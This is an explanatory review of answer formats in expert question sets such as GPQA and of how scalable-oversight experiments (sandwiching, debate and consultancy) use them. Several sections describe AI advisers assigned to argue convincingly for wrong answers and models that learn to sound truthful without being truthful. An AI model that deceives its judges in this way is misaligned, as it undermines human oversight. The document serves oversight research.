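# Multiple-choice and free-response formats in expert question sets for AI oversight research

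## Expert question sets and the choice of answer format

An expert question set is a collection of questions that specialists have written and checked, with an answer key. Developers mostly use such sets to measure what an AI model knows. Researchers who work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task, use them to test whether supervision works. They need questions that one group of people can answer and another cannot. The people who cannot answer stand in for the supervisors of a future system, and the others provide the check on whether the supervision worked. Whoever builds the set must also choose between a multiple-choice format, in which respondents pick from a list of answers, usually four, and a free-response format, in which they produce their own.

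### Sandwiching

An oversight experiment needs questions that some people can answer and others can't. If every participant can answer a question, they can catch a model's mistakes unaided and the experiment reveals little about oversight, but if nobody can, there is no way to check whether the supervisor decided correctly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design built around such questions, based on a 2021 proposal by Cotra that nobody had yet tested. In this design, known as sandwiching, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or access to anything the experts have written. The experts only evaluate how well the non-experts did at the end of the experiment.

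In the full version, the non-experts adjust the model until they believe it performs well. The experts then compare its behaviour with that of a model they supervised themselves, and the researchers revise the supervision technique and start again. The researchers want a technique that works on the first attempt, since no expert will be available to check a model that exceeds all experts.

Bowman and colleagues simplified this design in two ways. They left the model fixed, so participants could only talk to it, and they replaced the experts with an answer key. The second change requires something like multiple-choice questions, which researchers can score without an expert. No answer key exists for the task in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), where non-experts supervise a model that writes software requirements documents, and success is measured by how well a document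 reflects what the user intended.

The 2022 experiment used 100 questions from each of two existing sets. MMLU collects exam questions at high-school, undergraduate and professional level, and QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. On MMLU, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone scored at most 66%. On QuALITY, the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Both assisted averages were well below the published estimates for expert humans, which were 90% for MMLU (a hypothesised figure that nobody had measured) and 93.5% for QuALITY.

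General exam questions do not guarantee a gap between experts and every non-expert. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two groups of five, when participants worked alone, one scored far higher than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU). The researchers excluded both high scorers from the results because sandwiching depends on that gap.

The format also affected how participants worked. Some found it useful to ask the model separately whether each listed answer was true or false, restarting the conversation each time, and to look for inconsistencies. Without a list, they would have had to come up with candidate answers first. Some of the 18-point gain on MMLU may therefore depend on the format, but the experiment had no condition without answer options to measure how much. Bowman and colleagues list their reliance on unambiguous multiple-choice questions as a limitation.

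### Who uses a question

Three parties use each question in an experiment of this kind, and the format changes the work of all of them.

A model answering a multiple-choice question can compare the listed options, reject some and choose among the rest. In a free-response question it has to produce the answer itself, so a correct multiple-choice answer is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct free-response one.

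The expert who certifies the answer key normally answers the question independently of its writer, and the researchers check whether the two agree. For a multiple-choice question they only have to compare two letters, but free-response answers may be worded differently, so someone must judge whether they are equivalent. However, multiple choice gives the expert more to certify, because the recorded answer must be right and every other option must be wrong.

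The judge is the less informed person or model that must decide which answer is right, usually with help from a stronger system. Bowman's participants were judges in this sense. A list of answer choices limits the judge's decision to a few possibilities. In a debate, where two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers, the list also supplies those answers. Without a list, the judge must accept or reject a proposed answer, or the experimenter must find a rival answer.

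Researchers can replace most of the people in this arrangement. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used the answer key in place of experts and weaker language models in place of non-experts, which made it practical to run nine tasks with 128 questions each. The experts' judgement enters such a study only through the key, so an error in the key introduces error into the measured accuracy of every judge.

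### One question in three formats

One question from undergraduate chemistry is how many stereoisomers 2,3-dibromobutane has. Stereoisomers are molecules with the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. Two carbon atoms in this compound can each take either of two arrangements, and a textbook rule gives 2² = 4 combinations. But the two halves of the molecule are identical, so two of these combinations are the same molecule, and the correct answer is 3.

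| Format | What the answerer sees | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | How many stereoisomers does 2,3-dibromobutane have? (A) 1 (B) 2 (C) 3 (D) 4 | 25% |
| Two options | How many stereoisomers does 2,3-dibromobutane have? (A) 3 (B) 4 | 50% |
| Exact answer | How many stereoisomers does 2,3-dibromobutane have? Give a whole number. | No fixed value |

The stem is the question without its listed answers. The listed answers are the options, and the wrong ones are distractors. The chance level is the average score from random guessing. Here the distractor 4 will tempt someone who knows the rule but not the exception, and 2 will tempt someone who counts a pair of mirror-image molecules as one. 1 should tempt hardly anyone who knows what "stereoisomer" means. A two-option version can therefore be hard or easy depending on which distractor is kept. Kenton and colleagues made their two-option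 questions by pairing the correct answer with a randomly chosen distractor.

Free response covers any format in which the answerer sees only the stem and writes the answer. The exact-answer question in the third row of the table is a special case. Its answer is one short, fixed item, such as a number, a name or a formula, so a script can check it. Other free-response questions, such as "Why does 2,3-dibromobutane have fewer stereoisomers than the rule predicts?", may have two correct answers that share hardly any words, so a person or a model has to read each answer and judge whether it is correct.

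Multiple-choice options make almost any topic scorable, including topics where the right answer is a sentence or a judgement, and they give each side of a debate an answer to argue for. But they also let an answerer score by guessing or by eliminating weak distractors. Exact-answer questions have no list of options and are still easy to check, but far fewer questions have exact answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions, mixes the two formats.

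### GPQA

Oversight researchers, including Bowman, built GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", 2023) with these experiments in mind, and every question has four options. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, describe it as 448 questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes on average. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field reached 65%, or 74% after a correction for errors they recognised in retrospect.

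The non-experts' 34% is only nine points above chance. This difficulty for non-experts is what an oversight experiment needs most, because a judge who could find the answer with a search engine would not depend on the model's help. MMLU was much easier for non-experts, since Bowman's participants scored 57% on it without web search. The experts' score is more worrying, because roughly one in three of their responses disagreed with the answer key, and one in four still did after correction. Some of those disagreements must be expert mistakes on hard questions, but others may come from faults in the questions, and the percentage alone doesn't show how many are of each kind.

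GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, addresses this by including only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-expert validators did not. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, gives the second condition equivalently as no more than one correct answer among three non-experts. Because the rule selects for a wide gap between the two groups and excludes any question that either expert got wrong, the common description of Diamond as the hardest part of GPQA is accurate only for non-experts.

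The human scores for the full set therefore do not carry over to the subset. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another results page, gives the 65% and 34% for the 198 Diamond questions, whereas Zollicoffer and colleagues give them for all 448. Diamond includes only questions that both expert validators answered correctly, so their score on it is 100%. The non-experts cannot have averaged more than one in three. Neither number predicts how a new group of experts or non-experts would do, because the selection will have kept some questions on which the validators were merely lucky or unlucky.

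The sample questions that Vals AI reproduces show both sides of the trade-off. One asks for the energy of a state of a quantum oscillator and the number of independent states that share that energy. The answer is a short formula and a whole number, so the question would work equally well without options. Another gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would allow a physicist to tell them apart. Any sufficiently large difference would work, so the question has a single answer only because just one option is large enough, and the stem would have to be rewritten if the options were removed.

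### Where frontier models stand on Diamond

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out, according to Zollicoffer and colleagues. By 1 September 2026, the best result on Vals AI's page was 95.45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. Vals AI now treats the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. The order of the leading models means very little, because one question is worth about half a percentage point on a set of this size and the two companies' figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by almost a point (94.4% and 95.3%).

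The remaining errors may not be errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a statistical model to the responses of many language models and ranks questions by how strongly those responses favour an answer other than the key. Six of the 165 GPQA questions in the analysis scored above its threshold. Typically, weaker models answered these questions almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible distractor. The paper's interpretation is that the strong models were misled by a distractor written to fool non-experts, but the key may instead be wrong. The analysis cannot settle which explanation is right, because it assumes that GPQA's keys are correct on the ground that non-experts cannot reliably adjudicate them. GPQA does not look unusually faulty, since it supplied 0.86% of all the questions in the audit and about 0.7% of those above the threshold.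 But the six questions are 3.6% of the 165, which is close to the share of Diamond questions that the best models still get "wrong".

High scores on Diamond measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists GPQA among the "safety" datasets on which scores can rise simply because a model is more capable or was trained with more computing power. An oversight experiment measures how accurate a judge is with a model's help. The models' own scores matter to it because sandwiching requires a model that is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts, and the strongest models almost certainly no longer meet that condition. Experts scored 65% to 74% on the full set, and the leading models score above 95% on the Diamond subset. The two figures come from different questions, but a model that misses about one Diamond question in 25 is no longer below the experts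 in any useful sense.

This leaves little room for an assistance technique to show a benefit when the model gives its own best answer. A judge who accepted everything GPT-6 Astra proposed would score about 96%, and a perfect judge would get only seven or eight more of the 198 questions right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human participants that had a similar problem. None of the assistance protocols beat open consultancy alone, in which an adviser argues for the answer it prefers, and the paper notes how hard it is to help people outperform a model that is already highly accurate. An experimenter who wants to keep using Diamond can choose a weaker model as the adviser, or can instruct a strong one to argue for an answer that the key marks as wrong. The second option is straightforward with GPQA because every question comes with three wrong answers.

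## How debate and consultancy use listed answers

Nearly all the main experiments on debate and consultancy take existing multiple-choice questions and reduce them to two answers. This reduction determines which answer each adviser argues for, how often an adviser is wrong and what score counts as chance. It also causes much of the disagreement about what the results mean.

### From four options to two

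The stereoisomer question discussed earlier has four options: 1, 2, 3 and 4. The experimenter keeps the correct answer, 3, and one distractor, say 4, and drops the other two. In a debate, one debater argues for 3 and the other for 4, regardless of what they believe. After a few rounds, the judge, who has seen the question, both answers and the arguments, picks an answer, and a script checks that choice against the answer key.

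Consultancy uses the same pair of answers as debate but only one adviser, whom the judge can usually question before picking. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter tells the adviser which answer to defend, and that answer is correct half of the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, drew the adviser's side at random for each session. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran consultancy twice on every question, once for each answer, and so did Kenton and colleagues. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

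Other rules keep the comparison fair. Because a consultancy has one writer and a debate has two, Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's character limit, and Khan and colleagues allowed advisers 300 words per argument and each debater 150. Some model judges also favour an answer because of its position in the list. Khan and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-4 always chose answer A. They had their model judges decide every debate twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. Kenton and colleagues later randomised the order instead and got the same average accuracy with half as many judgements.

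### What the list supplies

A debate needs two opposed positions. If two models answer a question freely, they may agree and have nothing to debate, or they may both be wrong and leave the judge no correct answer to pick. Listing two options, exactly one of them correct, avoids both problems.

The distractor also provides a wrong answer to defend on every question, which is useful because a strong model makes too few mistakes of its own for researchers to study efficiently.

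A judge choosing between two answers with no other information has a 50% chance of being right. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges gave a probability for each answer before reading any arguments, and in 91% of debates these were between 45% and 55%. The judges started near chance because the questions were about science fiction stories they had not read. Judges do not always start there. Khan and colleagues used stories from the same collection, and their human judges scored 60% from the question and the two answers alone. On scientific questions, a judge who can rule out the distractor on sight starts well above 50%.

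Scoring is automatic, and it can reflect confidence as well as correctness because a judge can divide 100% between two fixed answers. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who never continues scores −1 for giving each answer 50% and 0 for giving the correct answer 100%.

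When scoring is automatic, the judge's real task is to predict the answer key. Michael and colleagues told their judges to look for the answer that the question writer had marked as correct. They acknowledge that when a question is ambiguous or mistaken, the debaters end up arguing about what the writer had in mind. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the marked answer was actually correct. They called it arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards incorrect 3% of the time. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%.

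Before the debates began, Kenton and colleagues turned some questions that would have worked as exact-answer questions into two-option questions. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers and no options. For each problem, they had a model write 32 short programs, ran them, and used one that gave the right number and one that gave a wrong number as the two options. For PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, they paired the correct chain of reasoning with a false version made by swapping "is" and "is not".

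### How each study picked the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues took their story questions from QuALITY, where each question has four options. People who had read the whole story had marked which wrong option was the best distractor, and the researchers kept the one with the most votes. Khan and colleagues also kept the best distractor, because their models tended to concede when told to defend a wrong answer, and did so less when the story made that answer somewhat plausible.

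Kenton and colleagues' random draw is easy to apply to any multiple-choice set, but it will sometimes produce a pair such as 3 and 1 for the stereoisomer question, which a judge with a little knowledge can settle without a debate. Compared with a rule that picks the best distractor, a random draw therefore probably raises the score of unaided judges and leaves less room for debate to improve it.

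### The baseline problem

Researchers usually measure debate against consultancy, so the result depends on how well a judge can do with a single adviser. Let p be the share of questions on which the adviser defends the correct answer. Let a be the judge's accuracy on those questions, and b the judge's accuracy when the adviser defends the wrong answer. Then:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a judge always believes the adviser, then a = 100% and b = 0%, so the judge's accuracy equals p. This is 50% in assigned consultancy, and 90% in open consultancy with an adviser who is right 90% of the time.

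| Judge | a | b | Assigned consultancy (p = 50%) | Open consultancy (p = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always believes the adviser | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Ignores the adviser and guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighs the arguments fairly well | 90% | 60% | 75% | 87% |

With the same skill, the third judge beats blind trust by 25 points in assigned consultancy but loses to it by three points in open consultancy. When the adviser is right 90% of the time, correct answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, so a judge who rejects 10% of the correct answers would have to catch more than 90% of the wrong ones to do better than blind trust.

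The same arithmetic can change whether debate looks better than consultancy. In an ordinary debate, each answer has a debater arguing for it, so the judge's accuracy doesn't depend on how often the debaters' model would have been right on its own. If judges score 84% with debate, they do nine points better than the third judge does with assigned consultancy, but worse than a judge who always trusts the adviser that is right 90% of the time.

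Critics conclude that assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, because nobody who deploys a model tells it to defend a wrong answer half the time, and a supervisor can always just accept what a usually reliable model says. Kenton and colleagues agree that the 50/50 assignment in their own study probably made consultancy easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* cites Sudhir and colleagues (2025), who also object to assigned consultancy and propose measuring how strongly a protocol rewards truth-telling over deception. It also cites Roger (2024), who introduced open consultancy in a more demanding form, where researchers train the adviser on the judge's verdicts so that it learns to justify its chosen answers as convincingly as possible. Kenton and colleagues left out this training, as did *Confirmation bias*.

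Michael and colleagues defend the assignment as a deliberate worst case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, the model may learn to sound truthful without being truthful. An adviser told to defend a wrong answer simulates that failure. The assignment also gives the judge the same even odds as in a debate, so a difference in results between the two protocols can't come from the judge knowing that the adviser is usually right.

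There is also a statistical reason for the even split. An open adviser with 90% accuracy is wrong on only ten out of 100 questions, far too few to estimate b with any precision. Assigned consultancy provides 50 such cases.

These are good reasons to use assigned consultancy to measure whether judges can catch a bad adviser. But to show that debate is worth using, a study must also compare it with open consultancy or with simply accepting the model's answer. If a study reports a and b separately, readers can roughly estimate the accuracy for any p. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against a wrong answer in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. They attribute this to the questions a model gets wrong by itself being harder than average, so b from assigned sessions is likely to be too optimistic.

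### Human debaters

In 2022, two studies by Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one and two turns on QuALITY questions, but the debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues later tried longer debates with more skilled debaters, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the whole story and reveal short quotations that the software verified as genuine. The judge saw only those quotations and the arguments, and decided when to end the debate.

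Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four for consultancies. When a human adviser defended the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time. In just over half of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to present that evidence.

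The researchers' scoring rule lowered a judge's score for longer sessions and for confident mistakes. Consultancy did worse under this rule than its raw accuracy suggests. The average judge scored −1.24 with a human consultant and −0.89 with human debaters. A judge who ignored everyone and answered 50% at the start would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average.

The ten-point difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the study was not a clean randomised comparison, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between. More importantly, trusting an honest expert would probably have worked better than either protocol. If readers of the story agree with the key about 92.5% of the time, as the debaters' ratings imply, a judge who believed an honest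 adviser who was free to choose an answer would be right about that often. Debate has an advantage here only for a supervisor who cannot count on the adviser's honesty, which is the situation Michael and colleagues set out to study.

The results changed when GPT-4 argued in place of the humans. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, which was not a significant difference. They were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the correct one. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's clumsy lies gave judges a strong clue, while some suspicion remained even when it was honest. The assigned 50/50 split probably added to this suspicion, since a judge who expects an adviser to lie half of the time has good reason to doubt a truthful one.

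### Model debaters

Khan and colleagues examined whether better model debaters would change this. They used QuALITY stories again, and their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, it wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge, with neither model needing the answer key.

| Judge | Unaided | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
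| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate beat consultancy for both kinds of judge. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read a finished transcript. The human judges' confidence was also informative about their accuracy. Keeping only the verdicts on finished debates in which the judge was at least 75% confident left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%.

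In the study's most cited finding, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers became more persuasive. Debaters improved more at defending correct answers than at defending wrong ones. The debate result suggests that training models to win debates could also make judges' verdicts more accurate.

The consultancy result follows partly from the design. Out of 100 assigned sessions, the adviser defends the correct answer in 50. If the judge sides with the adviser in 80 sessions, at least 30 of those verdicts must be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%. At a win rate of 100%, accuracy is exactly 50%, and Khan and colleagues added this point to the data when they fitted a line to their results. In open consultancy, by contrast, a judge with a perfectly persuasive adviser would be as accurate as the adviser. The experiment also found that selecting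 for persuasive arguments helped advisers more when they were wrong, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. But the downward slope doesn't show that more persuasive single advisers generally make judges less accurate.

Always agreeing with the adviser is again a hard baseline to beat. A model judge that could read the full story scored 92.5%. If an adviser that accurate chose its own side, this strategy would outperform both the model and human judges in the debates. As in Michael and colleagues' study, the comparison assumes that the adviser reports what it believes.

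Another limitation is that these judges depended on the debaters for access to the story. Khan and colleagues note that without certified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent a version of events that the judge could not check. When they tested the parts separately, model judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Much of debate's benefit on these questions therefore seems to come from showing the judge the right passages, which a science question with no source text does not have.

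### With and without a source text

Kenton and colleagues divided their nine tasks by what the judge could see. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In five others, called closed tasks, the debaters and the judge saw only the question and the two answers. The last task added images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and the adviser, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

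GPQA appeared in both forms. In the closed version, the debaters had only the question and their own knowledge of the science. In the other version, they could also quote from the expert's written explanation of the correct answer. Having the explanation makes the debaters' job far easier. It also means the task mostly tests whether a weaker judge can recognise the right evidence when a debater quotes it, whereas the closed version tests whether the judge can follow an argument about physics or chemistry.

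Debate gave higher accuracy than assigned consultancy in all three groups of tasks. The comparison with a judge who answers alone was much less favourable. On tasks with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, but a judge who could simply read the text did better still. On closed tasks, the effect depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037).
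- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and the researchers think it was too weak to learn much from the arguments.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so the debaters knew nothing that it didn't.

The two judges in the middle of this range are the most informative for oversight, and their results suggest that debate adds little or nothing when the debaters have no hidden text. This result deserves more weight than debate's wins over consultancy, because a supervisor can always answer alone and future supervisors will more often lack skill than lack a document. However, choosing the distractor at random may have hidden some of debate's benefit. Kenton and colleagues also point out that developers train models to answer questions directly but seldom to judge debates, and suspect that some training in judging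 would help.

In the study's open versions, the adviser chose freely between the two answers and was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would get the same scores, so they serve as the baseline. To test open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused the assigned sessions in which the adviser defended the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. They could do this only because assigned consultancy covers both answers to every question.

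Judges tended to believe the open adviser, so they were accurate when it was right and inaccurate when it was wrong. The researchers also tried open debate, in which one debater defends the model's preferred answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges caught far more of the model's mistakes this way but also rejected more of its correct answers. Overall, open debate was less accurate than open consultancy on tasks with a hidden text, and on the other tasks it matched consultancy only with the strongest judge. Open debate could still be the better choice if the verdicts are used for training, because rewarding a model's wrong answers would reinforce them.

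### Labelled options in later work

Later studies have kept the labelled options but changed where the wrong answer comes from. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, a larger set that covers 285 graduate disciplines. Two strong models answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions that exactly one model got right, so the wrong answer was always one that a strong model had chosen. In the debates, each model defended its own answer instead of being assigned a side.

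The study compares debate with disagreement resolution. In disagreement resolution, two models look for the specific point on which they differ, and either may adopt the other's answer after each exchange. A weaker model, the judge, then reads the transcript and gives the final answer. Across all 12 conditions, judges scored an average of 49.2% with debate and 62.1% with disagreement resolution. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of them.

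Unaided judges, who serve as the baseline, averaged 19.6%, but they had to choose from the full list of options. On the GPQA questions they scored between 23% and 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. In a debate, the judge sees which two answers are in contention, and exactly one of them is correct, so picking one at random scores 50%. Narrowing the list to two would by itself account for all of the apparent 30-point gain from debate, so the arguments seem to have added nothing on average.

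Disagreement resolution did better than a random pick but slightly worse than always siding with the stronger model of each pair, which would have scored 64.6%. To check whether this imbalance between the models explained their result, Jiang and colleagues resampled the questions so that each model was right about half of the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions, so its advantage over debate looks real. It is less clear that the judge contributed anything, because GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted the models' answer in 605 of the 607 sessions where they reached agreement. The protocol's accuracy is then essentially the accuracy of two models that talk a question over, and Jiang and colleagues state that they assume the models do so honestly.

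*Confirmation bias* tests open consultancy with human judges and also uses two labelled answers, A and B, in both of its experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four. Someone who always accepted that answer would have scored 75%.

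Participants scored 55% before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The second score is also higher than the 50% that blind trust yields in assigned consultancy, but it is significantly below the 75% that participants could have scored by accepting the model's answer every time. Half of the participants had first read arguments that the model wrote for both answers, in effect a one-turn debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant. They did better on questions where the model was wrong, but this result came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

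A later version of *Confirmation bias* also re-examines the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people with a model's help outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the MMLU questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The paper suggests that many of them answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else, which could explain the result. If participants were certain of 27% of the answers and, for the rest, accepted those of a model that was right 66% of the time, they would reach the observed 75% without catching any of the model's mistakes. The message counts don't prove that this happened, because easy questions also need less discussion.

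In the paper's main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-option questions. They read the model's written answer and could then check it online, and half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Assigned consultancy is poorly suited to detecting this problem because its judges have no reason to expect the adviser to be right.

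## Guessing and elimination in multiple-choice scores

A question set's published non-expert score may not indicate how well a debate judge would do alone if the experimenter cuts each question down to two answers. On GPQA, non-experts score 34% with four options. People can reach that score by knowing some of the answers, by ruling out some of the distractors or partly by luck. Their score with two options would depend on how they reached 34% with four.

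### The guessing formula

In the simplest model of a multiple-choice test, a person either knows the answer to a question or picks an option at random. Suppose someone knows the answers to a share s of the questions, and each question has k options. They get all the known questions right, plus one in k of the others, so their expected score is:

score = s + (1 − s)/k

Someone who knows 40 out of 100 four-option questions should therefore get 40 + 60/4 = 55 right. Solving for s gives the correction for guessing:

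s = (score − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

This is the number of points above chance, divided by the distance from chance to a perfect score.

Examiners have long used an equivalent rule, which gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong one. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces it to a 1924 description by Holzinger. With four options, the deduction is a third of a point. Someone with 34 right answers and 66 wrong ones gets 34 − 66/3 = 12 points out of 100, the same 12% that the formula above gives.

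### GPQA's scores after correction

The correction lowers the non-experts' score on GPQA from 34% to 12% and the experts' from 65% to about 53%, so the gap between them grows from 31 points to about 41. The experts' raw score is a little less than twice the non-experts', but after correction they appear to know more than four times as much.

The larger gap contains no new information, because with four options the correction multiplies every difference by 4/3. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated five-option exams in which everyone answered every question. With equivalent pass marks, exactly the same people passed with and without the correction. For the same reason, correcting language models' scores on GPQA Diamond would not change their ranking. It would also barely change the best scores, lowering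 96.3% to 95.1%.

The correction also widens the margin of error. If one person answers 100 four-option questions and gets 34 right, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points. After correction, the estimate is that the person knew 12% of the answers, with a margin of about 12 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from roughly zero to 24%.

The formula is more useful for comparing scores from questions with different numbers of options, because it puts them on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. With k = 2, Jiang and colleagues' averages of 49.2% for debate and 62.1% for disagreement resolution become about −2 and 24.

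### Ruling out distractors

Reading the corrected 12% as the share of GPQA answers that non-experts know requires the much stronger assumption that they had no idea about any of the other questions. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the idea that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Kanzow and colleagues expect most exam candidates to have some partial knowledge and to make informed guesses, and Pink and colleagues describe their own model as a simplified baseline that leaves out both. The assumption seems especially doubtful for GPQA's non-experts, who could probably reject an option or two after half an hour of searching the web, even when they could not find the answer.

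Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives an example of this. A candidate knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one distractor on each. If the candidate guesses among the remaining three options, they should get five right and ten wrong. Their corrected score is 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔ points, or 11% of the total.

The same candidate's raw score is 33%, almost exactly what GPQA's non-experts scored. Someone who can rule out two distractors on every question scores 50%, which the formula converts to knowing 33% of the answers.

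Mistaken beliefs, by contrast, can make the corrected score too low. Frary points out that a candidate who mistakes the correct answer for a distractor, and then guesses among the rest, is certain to be wrong. Suppose someone knows 20 answers out of 100, falls for a tempting distractor on 24 questions and guesses on the remaining 56. They should get 20 + 56/4 = 34 right. The formula again gives 12%, although this person knows 20% of the answers. The corrected score can therefore be too high or too low, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

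### From a four-option score to a judge's baseline

These differences matter when the experimenter keeps only one distractor for a debate. If the experimenter picks it at random, the person who knows nothing but can always discard one of the three distractors has a one-in-three chance of getting the one they can discard, which leaves only the correct answer. Otherwise they have to guess between two answers. Their expected score is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or 67%. Someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 12 + 88/2 = 56% on average.

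If the experimenter instead keeps the most tempting distractor, as Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues did, the person who relies on elimination may never get to eliminate an option. The table includes this case under three assumptions: this person can never discard the most tempting distractor, it always fools the third person, and the third person guesses when it is missing.

| Unaided judge | Four options | Corrected score | Two options, random distractor | Two options, most tempting distractor |
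|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 12%, guesses the rest | 34% | 12% | 56% | 56% |
| Knows nothing, always rules out one distractor | 33% | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| Knows 20%, is misled on 24%, guesses the rest | 34% | 12% | 56% | 48% |

All three people get the same score on the four-option test. If debate brought each of them to 75% with the most tempting distractor, it would appear to help them by 19, 25 and 27 points respectively. With a random distractor, it would appear to help the second person by as little as eight points. Experimenters can't calculate the baseline from GPQA's 34%, so they have to measure it by giving unaided judges the same pairs of answers that the debaters will defend, as Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues did.

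Real people mix these strategies from question to question. They may also reject an option because of how it is worded. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) treats wording that allows this as a flaw in the question.

### How people answer when they are unsure

Abu-Ghazalah, Dubins and Poon (2023), in *Dissecting Knowledge, Guessing, and Blunder in Multiple Choice Assessments*, asked students to rate their confidence in each answer. On one test, 42 students answered 40 questions with five options each. They were right about 41% of the time when they said they were not confident, twice the 20% expected from random guessing, and 62% of the time when they said they were partly confident.

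The students also got about 13% of their confident answers wrong. The simple model was therefore wrong about both their guesses, which were better than random, and their confident answers, which were sometimes false. These two errors tended to offset each other across the tests in the study, so a corrected score may be close to the share of answers a group knows even though the model behind it is wrong. These students had presumably studied the material, so their 41% does not estimate how GPQA's non-experts would do, but it shows that people who feel they are guessing may still know something useful.

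The researchers also tried to estimate, from the test scores alone, how much the students knew. They used a Bayesian model, which starts from an assumption about the answer and revises it using the data. Starting from the assumption that students knew 30%, 50% or 70% of the answers led to quite different estimates, because a given score can come from a lot of knowledge and poor guesses or from less knowledge and better guesses. More students or questions would not fix this, because the scores, unlike the confidence ratings, contain no information about how well people guess.

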